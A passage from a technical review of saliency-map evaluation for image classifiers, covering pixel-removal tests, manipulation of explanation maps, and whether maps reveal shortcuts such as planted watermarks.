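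They measured the leak on CIFAR-10 by training a ResNet-18 on the masks alone. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on complete images. A ROAR curve for this method could therefore stay high even if the remaining pixels contained no useful information.

The leak may also explain Rectified Gradient's large lead in KAR. Its maps tend to outline the object, so keeping only the marked pixels leaves a silhouette. The new network could recognise a horse from its silhouette even if the original network relied on something else. Training a network on Kim and colleagues' masks alone would test this.

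Rong and colleagues make the mask harder to see by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac16\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours})+\tfrac1{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If some of a pixel's neighbours are missing too, the equations for the missing pixels are solved together as one sparse linear system. A little random noise is then added to hide the exact linear relationship. This works fairly well because neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 are strongly correlated (0.89 for direct neighbours and 0.82 for diagonal ones). A small network trained to spot the replaced pixels almost never made mistakes when they were filled with a fixed colour, but made many more with this noisy linear interpolation.

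The new filling also made the results more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods, all based on integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, and computed rank correlations between different versions of the test:

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| most and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| most and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
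| with and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| with and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Because of the results in the last two rows, the remove and debias (ROAD) test drops retraining. It took 33 seconds per method, compared with 3,903 for ROAR. It also tests the network that the maps explain, which avoids the main objection to ROAR.

A correlation of 0.61 still leaves considerable disagreement. Rong and colleagues point out that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since a method could find irrelevant pixels well without ordering the relevant ones equally well.

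### Why blurred maps score well

Interpolation can restore much of what the test removes. If one pixel in an even blue sky is removed, the average of its neighbours is almost exactly the old colour, so the test has removed almost nothing. For a block of 50 adjacent pixels, interpolation can only spread the colours at the block's border across the inside. Removing a mast or an eye as a block therefore destroys it, while removing the same number of scattered pixels may leave every part of the object recognisable.

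These tests remove blocks of pixels when a map is smooth and scattered pixels when it is speckled. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD give better scores to blurrier maps. Applying a Gaussian blur or max-pooling to a finished map improved its score in most comparisons. Both operations use only the map, so they cannot add information about what the network uses. The better score must come from how the removed pixels are arranged.

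These tests favour smooth maps, which casts doubt on several of the results above. Grad-CAM's coarse grid always produces smooth maps, so it has an advantage over pixel gradients even if both are equally faithful. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful SmoothGrad variants removed whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread over the image. Blurring all the maps by the same amount would make the comparison fairer, but it would also discard any real detail in the sharper ones.

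### Replacement values in 2026

The choice of replacement still causes trouble in recent work. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared seven saliency methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They replaced patches of the scan with several fixed intensities. They also used attention masking, which makes the transformer leave a patch out of its computations entirely. The table shows the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better:

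| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| black, far below the normal range | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.008 |
| white, far above the normal range | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

When the extreme black value replaces the removed pixels, Grad-CAM looks hardly better than chance, probably because a few black patches disrupt the network wherever they are. The random order's score improves from 0.512 to 0.355 for the same reason. The best method also changes with the replacement value.

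The network was only 57% accurate on three classes and was tested on 116 scans, so the exact ranking means little for CIFAR-10. But extreme values are also a problem for small photographs. In a standardised CIFAR-10 image, a value of 10 would be far brighter than white. An ordinary convolutional network has no equivalent of attention masking, because a convolution needs a number at every position.

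Poolpol and colleagues also warn against comparing maps made for a particular class with maps that are the same for all classes. A removal test follows the probability of one class, so a map computed for that class has an advantage. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the classes, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random order's 0.512. For the misclassified airplane in the section on plain gradients, even a correct map of the airplane score would do badly in a test that follows the ship probability.

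### Maps optimised for the test

If the area under a curve defines a good map, one can search for the map with the best area. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel train a second network to do this in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026). This network takes the classifier's internal activations as input and outputs a ranking of the pixels. During training, their method, Ra-NEM, keeps a random number of the top-ranked pixels, replaces the others, and adjusts the second network, but not the classifier, to raise the probability of the predicted class.

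The faithfulness score was the insertion area minus the deletion area. Averaged over four ImageNet classifiers, Ra-NEM scored 0.494, compared with 0.374 for integrated gradients and 0.294 for the plain gradient. It ranked first on three of the classifiers but fifth on VGG-16. The scores also depended on what replaced the missing pixels. On one classifier, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 with zeros and 0.261 with a blurred copy of the image, although it stayed ahead of the two methods it was compared with.

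Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, divide each image into 64 regions and search separately in each image for a set of a fixed size that, shown alone, gives the class a high probability. One of their methods, TRACE, samples many sets of that size, keeps the best, and then samples the regions in those sets more often. They report the best insertion and deletion results so far on several ImageNet classifiers.

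They search for sets of regions because there may be no single ranking that is best at every set size. Suppose region A alone gives a probability of 0.6, B or C alone gives 0.3, A with either of them gives 0.7, and B and C together give 0.9. The best single region is A, but the best pair is B and C. A ranking that starts with A can't have the best pair in its first two places. A saliency map implies only one ranking, so for this network even the best possible map would be wrong about either the best single region or the best pair.

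A good score is weaker evidence for a method that uses the test to choose regions than for one that doesn't. There are about 150 billion ways to choose 10 of 64 regions, and some may raise the ship score because of how the network reacts to the edges of the mask. Gradient ascent carries the same risk.

Møller and colleagues try to reduce this risk by training with zero, blur and random replacement values. However, their evaluation uses the same three kinds, so it doesn't show how well the maps would do with an unfamiliar one. Better evidence comes from a test outside the training objective. When they randomised the classifier's weights, the new maps had a rank correlation of only 0.051 with the old ones, so the maps at least depend on the classifier.

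### Running a removal test

On a small CIFAR-10 network, it takes little extra time to include controls for most of these problems:

```
c = predicted class of the original image      # the same class throughout
for order in map, blurred map, edge detector, 100 random orders:
    for direction in highest first, lowest first:
        for filling in interpolation + noise, average colour, random colours:
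            for k in 0, 5, 10 .. 50% of the pixels:
                replace the first k pixels of the order
                record p[c], and S[c] minus the next highest score
average over images; also keep the ranking for each image
```

Removed pixels should be filled in before standardisation, with values clipped to between 0 and 1, so that the fill uses only colours a photograph could contain. If blurring a saliency map improves its score as much as switching to another method does, the methods' scores may differ only because some maps are smoother than others.

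## Changing the map without changing the prediction

A prediction depends on the class scores at one image, while a gradient also depends on how those scores change for nearby images. Researchers have therefore been able to change a saliency map drastically without changing the prediction, by rewriting the network in an equivalent form, altering the image slightly, or retraining the network.

### Shifting the inputs

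Suppose someone adds a constant *m* to every input of a trained network. If *W* and *b* are the weights and bias of the first layer, subtracting *Wm* from the bias cancels the shift:

$$W(x+m)+(b-Wm)=Wx+b$$

All later layers receive the same values as before, so the outputs are the same. The gradient with respect to the input is the same too, because the weights haven't changed.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared such a pair of networks on MNIST. One took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other took values from −1 to 0, and both had an accuracy of 98.3%. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient×input did not. The two-pixel network from earlier sections shows why. Subtracting 1 from both pixels turns the image (1, 0.5) into (0, −0.5), and black becomes (−1, −1):

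| Method | Original encoding | Shifted encoding |
|---|---|---|
| plain gradient | (6, −3) | (6, −3) |
| gradient×input | (6, −1.5) | (0, 1.5) |
| integrated gradients, black baseline | (6, −1.5) | (6, −1.5) |
| integrated gradients, zero baseline | (6, −1.5) | (0, 1.5) |

With gradient×input, the first pixel goes from most important to irrelevant, although the score is 4.5 in both columns. Integrated gradients leaves the map unchanged only if the baseline shifts with the data. SmoothGrad behaves like whichever method it averages.

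The shift can also differ from pixel to pixel. Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to every digit and adjusted the biases to compensate. The checkerboard then appeared in the maps from gradient×input, and in those from integrated gradients for every baseline they tried. They also designed a shift to make a cat appear in the gradient×input map for a chosen digit.

These results are less damaging to integrated gradients than they look. If the baseline carries the same checkerboard as the image, the difference between them is unchanged and the old map returns. The two networks also compute different functions of their inputs, so the differing maps don't violate the axiom of implementation invariance. Kindermans and colleagues propose input invariance as a separate requirement. Anyone who multiplies by the input should state the baseline.

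Kindermans and colleagues used a network of dense layers. A convolutional layer has only one bias per filter, so it can absorb a uniform shift but not a checkerboard-patterned one. In All-CNN-C, even a uniform shift changes the scores slightly unless the zero padding is also changed to *m*.

### Shifting all the class scores

The section on plain gradients mentioned another such change, which adds the same function *g*(*x*) to all ten class scores. The extra factor cancels in the softmax but not in the score gradients:

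$$\tilde S_c=S_c+g,\qquad \tilde p_c=\frac{e^{S_c}e^{g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}e^{g}}=p_c,\qquad \nabla\tilde S_c=\nabla S_c+\nabla g$$

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* concludes that a single class score and its gradient are meaningless on their own. Adding *g*(*x*) = *v*·*x* to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but shifts every score's gradient by *v*, which can be any image. If *v* is large enough, the maps for all ten classes look the same.

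*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, an ImageNet network. After the alteration, maps computed at the last convolutional layer from the class scores highlighted the upper left corner regardless of the class, while maps computed from the probabilities were unchanged.

This is an argument against differentiating a single class score, but it doesn't require going back to the probability, whose gradient nearly vanishes for confident predictions. *g* also cancels in the difference between the ship and airplane gradients, and in the gradient of a class score minus the average of all ten scores, which needs no extra backward pass.

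Ordinary training doesn't push the last layer towards a large shared part *g*, though it doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose the last layer is linear, with one weight vector per class. The derivative of the loss with respect to the weights for class *k* is (*p*ₖ − *y*ₖ) times the incoming activations, where *y*ₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These ten factors add up to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the average of the ten weight vectors. This average keeps its small random starting value, or shrinks if training penalises large weights.

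*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* offers another account of what score gradients contain. One can read a classifier as an implicit model of images, in which the probability of image *x* together with class *c* is proportional to the exponential of the class score. The score gradient is then

$$\nabla S_c(x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid c)$$

and points towards images that the network treats as more typical of the class. Adding *g* changes which images count as typical but not how the network classifies them. In experiments on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, training an 18-layer ResNet to match this implicit model to the data gave more structured and more explanatory gradients. Making the match worse had the opposite effect. The better match lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. If this account is right, a clear ship in a gradient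 map may reflect what the network has absorbed about ship photographs in general, and not only what separates ships from trucks.

In tests, no single output works best for every method. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) finds that CAM methods tend to do better with probabilities and integration-based methods with class scores, while results for other gradient methods fluctuate.

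### Altering the photograph

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) kept the network fixed and searched for a small change to the image that would alter the map as much as possible without altering the predicted class. In most of their examples, no colour value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. One version lowered the attributions of the pixels that had ranked highest, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as it could, and a third concentrated the attributions in a chosen region. For a photograph of a trailer truck, the third version moved the bright area of the map from the truck to a cloud above it.

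They measured how much the maps changed on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, using rank correlation and the overlap between the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels before and after. Randomly changing pixel values by 8 levels up or down reduced the average overlap to less than 30% for the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, and the deliberate changes had a much larger effect. However, random changes mostly left the overall shape of the map intact, so pixel overlap exaggerates the difference a viewer would notice.

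Their CIFAR-10 network resembled the first six layers of All-CNN-C, followed by a dense layer, and had an accuracy of 73%. The deliberate changes again beat random ones, and integrated gradients again held up best, but the maps were more stable than on ImageNet. Ghorbani and colleagues had expected this from a calculation with the matrix *H* of second derivatives of the score. For a small change *δ* to the image,

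$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta$$

In the simplest case, the score is a curved function *φ* of one weighted sum, S = φ(*w*·*x*), and each entry of the gradient changes by the fraction

$$\frac{\varphi''(w\cdot x)}{\varphi'(w\cdot x)}\;(w\cdot\delta)$$

If every colour value moves by *ε* in the direction of its weight's sign, *w*·*δ* equals *ε* times the sum of the absolute weights. When *w* has length 1 and its entries all have the same absolute value, that sum is the square root of the number of entries, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224×224 photograph. The same change per pixel then has seven times the effect on the larger image.

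This calculation doesn't explain a change in the map's pattern, because the gradient changes by the same fraction at every pixel. The gradient becomes longer or shorter, but the map looks identical after rescaling. The pattern can change only if the influence of at least two units shifts relative to each other.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, steered the map towards a picture of their choice. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog until its map matched that of a cat in another photograph. They did this for 100 ImageNet photographs with each of six methods, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP. Every photograph kept its classification, the typical change in the network's output was about 0.001, and the alterations were hardly visible. On CIFAR-10 they tested only LRP, on a VGG-16 with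 about 92% accuracy, and showed two successful examples. These show that the manipulation can work on small images, but not how often it succeeds.

### Curvature, and a smoother ReLU

Images with the same score lie on a contour, like points of equal height on a hillside. The gradient at any image is perpendicular to the contour through it. The gradient's direction therefore barely changes along a nearly straight contour, but where the contour bends sharply, a small move along it turns the gradient while the score stays constant.

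In a ReLU network the contours are straight segments that meet at corners, where units switch on or off. The images (0.96, 1.96) and (1.04, 2.07) lie on either side of such a corner in the two-pixel network. Both have a score of exactly −1, but their gradients are (1, −1) and (7, −4). A full-sized network has far more of these corners.

Dombrowski and colleagues turn this picture into a bound for networks that use softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU:

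$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big),\qquad \lVert n(x)-n(x_0)\rVert\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(x,x_0)\le\beta\,C\,d(x,x_0)$$

Here *n* is the gradient scaled to length 1, *d* is the distance between the two images along the contour, λ is the contour's curvature, and *C* depends on the network. A large *β* makes softplus almost identical to the ReLU and the bound useless, while a small *β* rounds the corners and limits how far the gradient can turn.

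The proposed remedy is to keep the trained weights and replace each ReLU with softplus only while computing the map. Setting softplus's parameter *β* to around 1 worked well. In the two-pixel network, this makes the gradients on either side of the corner nearly identical, at (3.67, −2.20) and (3.75, −2.24). On manipulated ImageNet photographs, lowering *β* brought back the original maps. It was also considerably harder, though not impossible, to find new manipulations that worked against the smoothed maps.

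For a single ReLU unit, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that softplus smoothing gives the same result as averaging gradients over noisy inputs, as SmoothGrad does. The noise has a bell-shaped distribution with a spread of about 1.7/*β*. In deeper networks the two methods give only similar results, but softplus needs one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

The smoothed map comes from a slightly different function, however, so it is worth checking that the softplus network still gives roughly the same class scores. Dombrowski and colleagues also found that as *β* falls, the gradient maps look more like those from guided backpropagation and LRP. Maps from these two methods can be stable because they partly copy the photograph. Some of the stability gained by smoothing may have the same cause, and a randomisation test on the smoothed maps would help to check this.

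### Is a changed map a wrong map?

Ghorbani and colleagues themselves give the best defence of the plain gradient. The gradient measures the network's sensitivity at one image, and the altered photograph is a different image. If the sensitivity differs between the two, both maps are correct and the fragility is in the network.

This defence holds for the gradient as a measurement of the derivative, but it makes the gradient less convincing as an explanation. Someone who looks at a map of a ship usually wants to know what made the network classify it as a ship, and it would be odd if the answer moved from the hull to a cloud while the photograph and all ten probabilities stayed almost the same. The defence is also of little help to guided backpropagation and LRP, because their maps are not derivatives of the score.

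Covering parts of each photograph can test whether the network now relies on the cloud or only the map has changed. If the network relies on the cloud, covering it should lower the ship score in the altered photograph but not in the original. If covering the hull has the same effect in both photographs, the change in the map doesn't reflect a change in what the network uses.

### Networks retrained to mislead

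Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, left the photographs alone and continued training three ImageNet networks, rewarding them for misleading maps as well as for correct classifications. In one variant, Grad-CAM was supposed to highlight the frame of every photograph:

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Grad-CAM maps misled |
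|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% |

The last column covers 10,000 validation photographs, so the effect was not limited to images used in training. The figures in that column depend on a threshold that Heo and colleagues chose themselves. They also tried to swap the maps for two classes in pictures that contained both an elephant and a fire engine. The swap worked for most pictures on ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM but almost never on DenseNet-121. Networks retrained to mislead one method often misled others too.

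The retrained networks might have changed which regions they relied on, in which case the new maps would be right. Heo and colleagues tested this on a DenseNet-121 retrained to hide the regions that Grad-CAM had originally marked. When they removed pixels in the order given by the original map, confidence fell at almost the same rate in the original and retrained networks. Removing pixels in the order given by the new map reduced confidence less than removing them in a random order. Removal tests have faults, but the close match between the two networks is good evidence that the retrained one still relied on the old regions.

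Heo and colleagues misled Grad-CAM even though it had passed the randomisation tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, so passing those tests does not protect a method against this kind of manipulation. Adversarial training does not prevent it either, since they also misled Grad-CAM on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. SmoothGrad was more resistant. To mislead it convincingly, they had to accept a drop of around 10 percentage points in top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the correct class is among the network's five highest-ranked classes.

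*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) explains why accuracy survives and repeats the experiment on CIFAR-10. The explanation uses the surface of natural images from the section on noisy gradients. Suppose again that natural images have two equally bright pixels. Adding 4(*x*₁ − *x*₂) to the score changes nothing on any natural image, because *x*₁ = *x*₂, but it turns a gradient of (2, 1) into (6, −3). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and probably far fewer natural directions of change, so most of the gradient can be manipulated. Anders and colleagues prove that if there are *d* natural directions among *D* values, some network matches the original's outputs on all natural images but has gradients within a mean squared error of *d*/*D* of any chosen map, when the gradients and the map are both scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

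In one experiment, a VGG-16 was trained to imitate another network's outputs while its maps showed the number 42. The maps had a structural similarity of around 0.8 to the target, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single retrained network produced manipulated maps under the plain gradient, gradient×input and integrated gradients.

Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the surface. This made the maps of the original and manipulated networks look alike again and reduced their noise. However, the surface has to be estimated. For CIFAR-10 they used an autoencoder, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and any detail the autoencoder misses will be missing from the map.

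This kind of retraining matters most to an auditor who receives a finished network from someone with a reason to hide something. A person who has just trained a small CIFAR-10 network for their own use can rule out such retraining, but still has to consider the instability that comes with ordinary training.

### Maps from separate training runs

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) reports that two networks with the same architecture and training data can have different gradient maps if they start from different random weights, even when their predictions agree. It reports that replacing a single training example can have the same effect. A theorem in the paper suggests that networks of similar quality can have arbitrarily different gradients. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) had already found that gradient explanations differed between runs outside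 image classification.

The surface of natural images gives a rough idea of how large the differences could be. Suppose two networks behave identically on natural images and a share *q* of each gradient's squared length lies along the surface. If the remaining parts are unrelated, the expected cosine similarity between the two gradients is simply *q*. With *q* = 0.1, the maps would have almost nothing in common, although the networks agree about every photograph. Averaging the gradients of ten such networks would raise the share along the surface from 10% to 53%:

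$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)/n}=\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.09}\approx0.53$$

The averaged map explains the average of the ten networks' scores, so it can't show what any one network does. Real networks also differ in how they respond to natural changes, and where they do, their maps should differ too.

Maps from separately trained networks agree more when they are coarser. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) compares two ResNet-50 networks trained on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs. Blurring made their maps more similar for both the plain gradient and integrated gradients. It also reduced differences caused by the training recipe, but occasionally changed a map's appearance significantly. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) acknowledges that maps vary with the random seed, but reports that correlations between the attributions of whole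 image regions remained highly stable for ResNet-50 and Inception v3. Agreement at this level is weaker evidence when most photographs have the object in the middle, because even maps of unrelated networks would then agree to some extent.

On CIFAR-10, where training is fast, it is easy to measure the variation directly:

```
train net[1] .. net[10] with different random seeds
for x in test images to which all ten give the same class c:
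    A = maps of net[1] .. net[10] for x and c
    B = maps of net[1] for ten copies of x, each colour value
        moved up or down at random by 2 brightness levels
    record the average rank correlation within A and within B
```

If the correlation is low within A but not within B, the maps depend on the training run. If both correlations are low, a single network's map is unstable around that photograph, so comparing it with another network's map gives only weak evidence of how the two networks differ.

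## Finding out what a network relies on

People most often want to use a saliency map to learn whether a classifier relies on the object or a shortcut. To test whether the maps can show this, experimenters make a classifier rely on a feature they choose, then check whether the maps highlight it.

### Planting a cause

Adding a watermark to every photograph of a ship doesn't guarantee that a network will use it, because the network can still identify the ship by its hull. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found this fault in an earlier experiment, which gave dogs and birds different backgrounds and treated a map as correct only if it marked just the background. A network trained on those images could classify them accurately from either the background or the animal alone.

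Researchers can test what a network relies on by first changing some of the labels at random. With two classes, they keep each label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise, so a network using only the original photograph has an expected accuracy of at most max(*r*, 1 − *r*). This limit is 50% when *r* = 0.5, because the labels are then random. The researchers next add a watermark to every image whose new label is positive. If a network then reaches 95% accuracy, it must be using the watermark, since the probability of guessing that well on 200 test images is about 10⁻⁴⁴.

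A correct map should put nearly all its attribution where the planted feature can appear. For a region *F* and attributions *sᵢ*, the share is

$$\text{Attr}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

The region has to include every place where any version of the feature could appear, even on images that lack the feature. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. The network may classify an image as negative because the top is empty, and a map that marks the empty top would then be right.

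Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on a pair of easily confused bird species, with 1,000 training photographs of 224×224 pixels per species. They gave each network one of five planted features: a blurred periphery, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise or a watermark. Seventy networks exceeded 95% accuracy. Zhou's team computed maps with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and two methods from outside this family, LIME and SHAP. LIME hides regions of the image and fits a linear model to the network's outputs. The version of SHAP they used averages gradients between the image and many baselines.

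None of the five methods consistently put its attribution in the right region. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in the right regions, which covered 40% of the image. An uninformative map with equal attribution everywhere would score 40%, so SHAP was only about halfway between that and a perfect score.

The maps usually showed the presence of a watermark more readily than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark and predicts the negative class by default. For the plain gradient, the ReLU could explain the difference. If the unit that detects the watermark is off, its gradient is zero, so the map stays dark where the watermark would have been, even though its absence decided the prediction.

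The maps also did not reliably follow the network's growing use of the planted feature. The share should have risen with accuracy during training, but it rose clearly only for SHAP with watermarks. The trend was weak or noisy for other combinations. SHAP also detected large watermarks more easily than small ones, although people need the most help with artefacts they can hardly see.

When *r* is above 0.5, the birds also carry information, and the watermark's correct share depends on how that share is defined. Zhou and colleagues use the Shapley value, which averages how much a feature adds to accuracy when it is included first and when it is included second. For a perfect classifier, the watermark adds 0.5 if included first and at least 1 − *r* if included second. Dividing the average by the total gain of 0.5 gives a share of at least 1.5 − *r*, or 80% for *r* = 0.7. SHAP's share for watermarks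 fell as *r* rose, as it should, and the plain gradient stayed in the expected range for images that had a watermark. Neither result held for the other planted features.

High accuracy proves that the planted feature decides the prediction, but the class score may still be sensitive to small changes elsewhere in the image. The plain gradient measures this sensitivity, so some attribution outside the planted region could accurately reflect it, but would still mislead someone looking for the cause of the prediction. The bright corner patch in Kim and colleagues' maps may reflect such sensitivity.

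Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a visualisation method before using it to analyse a network. The developer trains a network that is certain to use a known feature, then checks whether the method marks that feature. On CIFAR-10, this requires only a small network and one set of altered images. A method that marks a watermark may still miss water, which is larger, varies more and has no sharp outline.

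### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines a harder case than the dry run, in which the developer does not know where to look. The researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. They attached one of three artificial signals to a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

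They first confirmed by intervention that a network used the signal. They added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction changed to the class linked with the signal. A network counted as a shortcut network if this share was above 85%, and as normal if it was below 10% for every signal and class. They then compared maps using structural similarity, where they regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak resemblance and values above 0.75 as strong. These are the results for dog photographs and the tag:

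| Maps compared | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortcut network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| normal network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| both networks on tagged images | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| both networks on untagged images | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

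Every method marked the tag about as strongly for the normal network (second row), which didn't rely on it, as for the shortcut network (first row), which did. With the plain gradient, the normal network's maps resembled the tag slightly more. A bright tag in these maps is therefore almost no evidence of a shortcut. The false alarms were less severe on hand X-rays, where the figures were 0.65 to 0.81 for the shortcut network and 0.46 to 0.61 for the normal one.

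The last row represents a user who has only ordinary photographs, without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert such a user. The figures of about 0.4 mean that the two networks' maps differed, but the maps of two normal networks trained separately also differ, and the table does not include that comparison. In practice, the user would also have no normal network to compare with.

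The blurred background was harder to find, even for someone who knew about it. Similarity to the correct map was only 0.13 to 0.35 across the three datasets. An appendix table appears to give much higher values, 0.49 to 0.92, for the same comparison on hand X-rays, so the size of this drop is uncertain.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some were told about possible shortcuts and others were not. The table gives the median ratings:

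| Aid | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Shortcut network, not told | Shortcut network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. Only people who had TCAV and knew about possible shortcuts rejected the faulty network, which relied on a shortcut. SmoothGrad maps lowered the network's median rating from 4 to 3, so they may have raised some doubts, but a 3 would not keep the network out of use.

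*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also evaluates explanation methods on shortcuts that the user doesn't know about, but argues, more optimistically, that some of the methods may be effective. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* looks for shortcuts in the training images instead. It measures whether a weight change that lowers the loss on a training image would also lower it on the test image, then differentiates this measure with respect to the training image's pixels. This gives a map of the parts of the training image that influenced the prediction. The paper reports that such maps revealed shortcuts based on small patches, which ordinary saliency maps missed.

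### Networks that need only a few pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* that CIFAR-10 networks can classify images from pixels that look meaningless, whereas a person can recognise a planted watermark.

A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the class probability above a threshold when the average colour replaces all the others. The search for one starts from the complete image. It masks each remaining pixel in turn, permanently removes the one whose loss lowers the confidence least, and repeats this until no pixels are left. It then restores pixels in reverse order until the probability is above the threshold again. For 1,024 pixels this takes up to 1,024 + 1,023 + … + 1 = 524,800 forward passes, or 30 to 60 seconds per image. The search uses no derivatives, so the speckle of gradient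 maps can't be the reason the subsets look scattered.

With a threshold of 99%, the average subset for a ResNet20 contained 2.36% of the image, about 24 pixels. For the main comparison, Carter and colleagues kept the last 5% of pixels to be removed, about 51 per image, and measured accuracy on the test set:

| Network | Complete images | Selected 5% | Random 5% | New network trained on selected 5% | New network trained on random 5% |
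|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The original networks lost almost no accuracy when they were given only the selected pixels, and their average confidence rose by 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points.

Four people then classified 100 test images, ten from each class. The networks had classified all of these images correctly with at least 99% confidence. With 5% of the pixels, the people were right 19.2% of the time, compared with an estimated 94% for complete images. Carter and colleagues suggest that people did better than the 10% expected from guessing because they used colour, since blue sky makes an airplane, ship or bird more likely.

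The network may also use other pixels when given the whole photograph. If either the hull or the water alone is enough for a confident prediction, the search can keep the water and discard the hull. The choice of pixels depends partly on the search method, since a second method, which uses gradients to remove many pixels at a time, found different subsets on CIFAR-10, mostly near the edges of the image.

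The subsets also depend on the network. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but another trained the same way reached only 25.8% on them. A search through half a million altered images may find combinations that happen to suit one network, much as gradient ascent does.

Carter and colleagues argue that the subsets nevertheless contain real regularities of CIFAR-10, because new networks trained on them did well on the subsets of test images. However, the original network's predicted class determined which pixels to keep, so the positions of those pixels may reveal that class, just as the shape of the mask did in Rong and colleagues' removal tests. The new networks could then reach the original's accuracy by inferring its predictions from the mask. Training a network on the masks alone would show how much they reveal about those predictions.

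The original networks remained confident after nearly everything a person would recognise had been removed, and that finding doesn't depend on this argument. An adversarially trained network was also confident on meaningless subsets of pixels, so a network with clean gradient maps can still have this problem. Averaging the outputs of several networks made the subsets larger, as did randomly dropping 20% of the pixels during training and testing.

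If a network classifies an image as a ship based on 24 scattered pixels, a faithful map will highlight those pixels and look like noise. An edge detector applied to the same image will trace the hull and look far more sensible. Carter and colleagues warn that methods which favour what people expect to see can hide a network's reliance on such pixels. A sensible-looking map is therefore not evidence of faithfulness, and neither is a noisy one, because a faulty method can also produce noise.

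### When attributions cannot answer the question

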